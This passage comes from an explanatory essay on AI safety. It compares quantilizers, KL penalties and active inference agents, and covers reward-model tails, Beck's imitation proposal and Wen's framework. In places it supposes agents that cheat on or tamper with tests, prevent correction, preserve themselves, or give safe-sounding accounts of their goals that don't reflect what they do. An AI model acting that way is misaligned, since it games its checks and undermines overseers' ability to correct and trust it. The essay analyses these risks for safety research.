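A designer can fix this by capping the scores. If all the scores lie between 0 and 1, a KL-regularized agent can't multiply any action's probability by more than exp(1/λ), so with λ = 0.434 it has the same guarantee as a quantilizer with q = 0.1. In the example, capping the disaster's score at 1 and setting λ = 1 reduces its probability from 93% to 0.16%. However, this protection disappears at the small values of λ common in fine-tuning, because at λ = 0.001 the limit is e¹⁰⁰⁰.

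### Heavy tails

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that a KL limit can fail completely when scores have no cap. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. In the paper's model, the reward is the sum of true utility and an error. Whether the limit fails depends on how rare very large errors are. They are less rare when the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of it exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows.

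If rewards under the reference policy are heavy-tailed, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average reward and a KL divergence from the reference policy arbitrarily close to zero. For example, suppose the chance of a reward above x is 1/x² for any x of at least 1. The average reward is then 2, and the chance of a reward above one million is one in a trillion. A new policy could raise that chance to one in 20,000 and otherwise act as before. Its average reward would be about 102, but its KL divergence would be less than 0.001.

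This policy makes some actions 50 million times as likely, which no quantilizer with a reasonable q could do. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 would get an average reward of 6.3 and have a one in 100 billion chance of a reward above one million.

If the huge rewards come from errors, the new policy is almost never actually better than the reference policy. Kwa and colleagues call this result catastrophic, but they mean only that optimizing brings no gain in true utility over the reference policy. Outside their model, errors could be worse, since an action that earns a mistakenly high reward may also do damage.

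They also study an agent that chooses at random among actions whose reward passes a threshold, which they note could represent a satisficer. Raising the threshold is the same as lowering a quantilizer's q. When errors are heavy-tailed and independent of true utility, the benefit again disappears as the threshold rises, because nearly every action that passes does so through error in its reward. The 1/q limit still holds at each q, so a quantilizer with a moderate q remains protected from rare disasters, but lowering q further eventually makes it useless.

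When errors are light-tailed and independent of true utility, true utility can instead grow without limit as the penalty gets weaker. Kwa and colleagues therefore measured the tails of two reward models, programs that score a language model's answers. They scored 30,000 random strings with each, and used the larger one to score 16,000 strings written by a chat model. Most results looked light-tailed, though the larger model's scores on random strings were ambiguous.

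Kwa and colleagues also searched directly for strings with very high scores. A policy that output the best string they found 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 but gain only 0.026 points of reward, so the dangerous policies in the theorem don't seem to exist for this reward model. The models were small by present standards. Kwa and colleagues also think that errors in practice are probably not independent of true utility, and they conclude that the KL penalty can't by itself explain why fine-tuning had worked as well as it did.

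In 2024, Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and colleagues pointed out a different problem, which arises when the reference policy is a prediction of what a trusted person would do. A careful predictor never rules out an action just because it hasn't happened yet. For example, if someone makes 10,000 decisions without ever pressing a certain button, a standard rule for estimating probabilities still gives the button a probability of about one in 10,000. A policy that always presses it then has a KL divergence of 9.2 nats from the reference policy (nats are the unit when we use natural logarithms). That is a small penalty compared with a large reward, even if the person would never have pressed the button. A quantilizer with this reference policy has the same problem, since with q = 0.01 it may press the button up to 1% of the time.

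Many newer training tasks reward an answer only for passing a test, so their rewards can't be heavy-tailed. At a very small λ, the ideal policy for such a task keeps only the passing answers, in their original proportions. This policy is exactly a quantilizer, with q equal to the share of the original model's answers that pass. If 20% pass, no answer becomes more than five times as likely, so a model that originally passed by cheating in 0.1% of its answers should do so in 0.5% of them after training.

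That limit is weakest on hard problems. If only one answer in 10,000 passes and half of the passing answers cheat, the ideal policy cheats half the time. Training can also break the limit by settling on one of several equally good answers, as it did with the numbers 1 and 2.

### Preferences about outcomes don't limit actions

An active inference agent's preference distribution, C, applies to outcomes, while a quantilizer's limit applies to actions. Suppose C covers only the temperature of a room, at 90% warm and 10% cold, and the agent can heat the room by burning either logs or the neighbour's fence. Each plan has a 90% chance of leaving the room warm, which matches C exactly, so both have zero risk. If the agent observes the temperature directly, both plans also have the same expected free energy, G, so an agent that samples plans will burn the fence half the time.

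Suppose the reference policy imitates an ordinary householder, who would burn the fence one time in 100,000. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 burns it at most one time in 10,000, even if nobody mentioned fences to it.

A designer can extend C to cover the fence, and the agent will then take more care than the quantilizer does. If C gives a burnt fence a probability of one in a million and the agent matches C exactly, the fence burns one time in a million. But if the best available plan still has a risk of 0.1, the fence could burn up to 1.2% of the time, 12,000 times as often as C specifies, because risk is a KL divergence and so limits only an average. The agent also compares C with its own predictions, so C gives no protection if the agent wrongly believes that the fence is firewood, whereas the quantilizer's limit holds whatever the agent believes.

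Suppose that, in the example with 1,000 actions, the designer's mistake is in C itself. Each action leads to its own outcome, and the designer uses the flawed measure to make C proportional to exp(score). C gives the disaster a probability of 93%. An agent that samples plans with a plan precision (γ) of 1 causes the disaster 93% of the time, and an agent that takes the plan with the lowest G causes it every time.

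An active inference agent can still have a quantilizer's guarantee if its habits provide one. When the agent samples plans in proportion to habit × exp(−γG), no plan becomes more than

exp(γ × (highest G − lowest G))

times as likely as it is by habit. To get the guarantee of a quantilizer with q = 0.1, the agent needs γ times the range of G to be no more than 2.30. An agent with γ = 1 that prefers A to B by 0.7 to 0.3, and can have either for certain, easily meets this condition. Its values of G are 0.357 and 1.204, so no plan becomes more than 2.3 times as likely.

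The condition fails when preferences are sharp. If guaranteed rewards range from 0 to 1 and the preference sharpness β is 20, the limit on the ratio is e²⁰, or about 485 million. The ratio has no limit for an agent that always takes the plan with the lowest G. The habits must also come from someone trustworthy and stay fixed, unlike habits an agent learns from its own past behaviour.

The designer could instead rank the plans by G, keep the top tenth of the habit prior and sample from that, which would make the agent a quantilizer with −G as its utility function. In both designs the guarantee comes from limiting how far the agent departs from its habits, and it would also hold if an ordinary reward replaced C.

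Da Costa, Gavenčiak and colleagues (2024), in *Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents*, suggest a way to make C cover more of what people care about. The agent would learn a model of how other people see the world, including their preferences, and then act to fulfil those preferences. An agent that understood the neighbour would know about the fence. Da Costa and colleagues also sketch a version of Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics in which agents act cautiously to minimize harm to others, and they describe the paper as a roadmap for later numerical studies. The safety of such an agent would depend on how well it understood people, and quantilizers avoid that kind of dependence.

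### Copying what people do

Another suggestion is to include actions in the preference distribution. Jeff Beck made it in a LessWrong discussion of *Why I'm Not Into the Free Energy Principle*, an essay by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes about the theory behind active inference. Beck's side of the exchange is in *All of Jeff Beck's Comments + Replies*.

Beck worries that a reinforcement learning agent with the goal of ending world hunger might kill everyone. In his alternative, the designer first observes people making decisions in some area and records how often each combination of action and outcome occurs. An agent then learns to reproduce this joint distribution, which should make it behave like an average person. If the designer wants better results without drastic actions, a second agent learns to produce a new distribution of outcomes while keeping the distribution of actions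 the same. Beck accepts that some outcome distributions will be impossible to achieve, and suggests changing the target in small steps and retraining each time.

An agent can change the outcomes without changing how often it takes each action, by changing when it takes each one. Suppose 30 of a doctor's 100 patients need antibiotics. The doctor prescribes them to 30 patients, only 20 of whom need them. An agent could also write 30 prescriptions, but give them to the 30 patients who need them.

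The same freedom makes the proposal less safe than it sounds. An agent with a badly chosen target could prescribe penicillin at the usual rate but give it to the patients who are allergic to it. The designer could prevent this by fixing how often the agent takes each action in each situation, but then the agent would behave exactly as people do and couldn't improve outcomes. A quantilizer is a compromise between these two approaches, because it can limit how much more likely each action becomes in a given situation without fixing its probability.

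Byrnes liked the aim of making AI follow human norms but doubted that anyone could collect the data. Most human actions are invisible, such as deciding what to think about or recalling a memory. Visible actions are also hard to identify, since an observer may not be able to tell a deliberate movement from a jostle or a gust of wind. And the most valuable outcomes, such as a new invention, have never happened before, so no record of past actions includes them.

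Byrnes also asked whether a program could count as both an active inference agent and a reinforcement learning agent. Beck replied that each can be translated into the other with a suitable reward function and method of inference, and that they are more or less equally expressive. In Beck's view, the advantage of the free energy approach is that a distribution of actions and observations is enough to define an agent, which helps when we can watch behaviour but don't know the reward behind it.

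This reply suggests that any safety in the proposal comes from the human data. If the two kinds of agent can be translated into each other, a reinforcement learner trained to match the same joint distribution would be equally safe. Byrnes remained sceptical that anyone could build a highly capable AI this way, partly because he thinks understanding the world better than people do requires learning by trial and error. Beck's collected comments don't include an answer to this objection.

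### A framework for "inherently safer" AI

Wen (2025), in *A Framework for Inherently Safer AGI through Language-Mediated Active Inference*, makes a stronger claim for active inference. Wen proposes a hierarchy of agents built on language models and argues that minimizing surprise makes these agents naturally averse to risk and responsive to correction. They would state their beliefs and preferences in sentences people can read. Human values would sit at the top of the hierarchy, and each agent would pass preferences down to the agents below it.

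The paper reports no experiments. Wen calls the work conceptual and the predictions hypothetical, and proposes future tests on ARC, a set of visual puzzles. The tests would measure how agents respond to human feedback mid-task, whether their preferences drift, and how easily people can follow their reasoning.

The argument from surprise is incomplete, because an agent that finds corrections surprising could reduce its surprise either by learning to expect them or by preventing them. Which it prefers depends on C. Writing C in words may help people notice a bad preference, but C still won't cover anything the words leave out. One of Wen's examples is a preference for simple solutions that satisfy all test cases, and an agent could meet that preference by tampering with the tests.

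Wen also expects agents to learn when to stop. In one example, an agent that has spent 15 minutes and a million tokens (pieces of text) on a puzzle sets it aside for the next one. This resembles Simon's account of satisficing, in which effort is limited.

Wen doesn't expect active inference to remove the usual dangers of goal-directed agents, and predicts that under evolutionary pressure, agents will develop strategies for managing resources and preserving themselves. As a safeguard, they would have to explain such goals as extensions of their core preferences and keep a record that people could check. But Wen criticizes another approach to AI safety because models might learn to give safe-sounding answers that don't reflect what they do. Agents that explain their own goals in words could do the same. The proposed ARC puzzles would also reveal little about side effects, because each is a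 small grid of coloured squares with nothing around it to damage.
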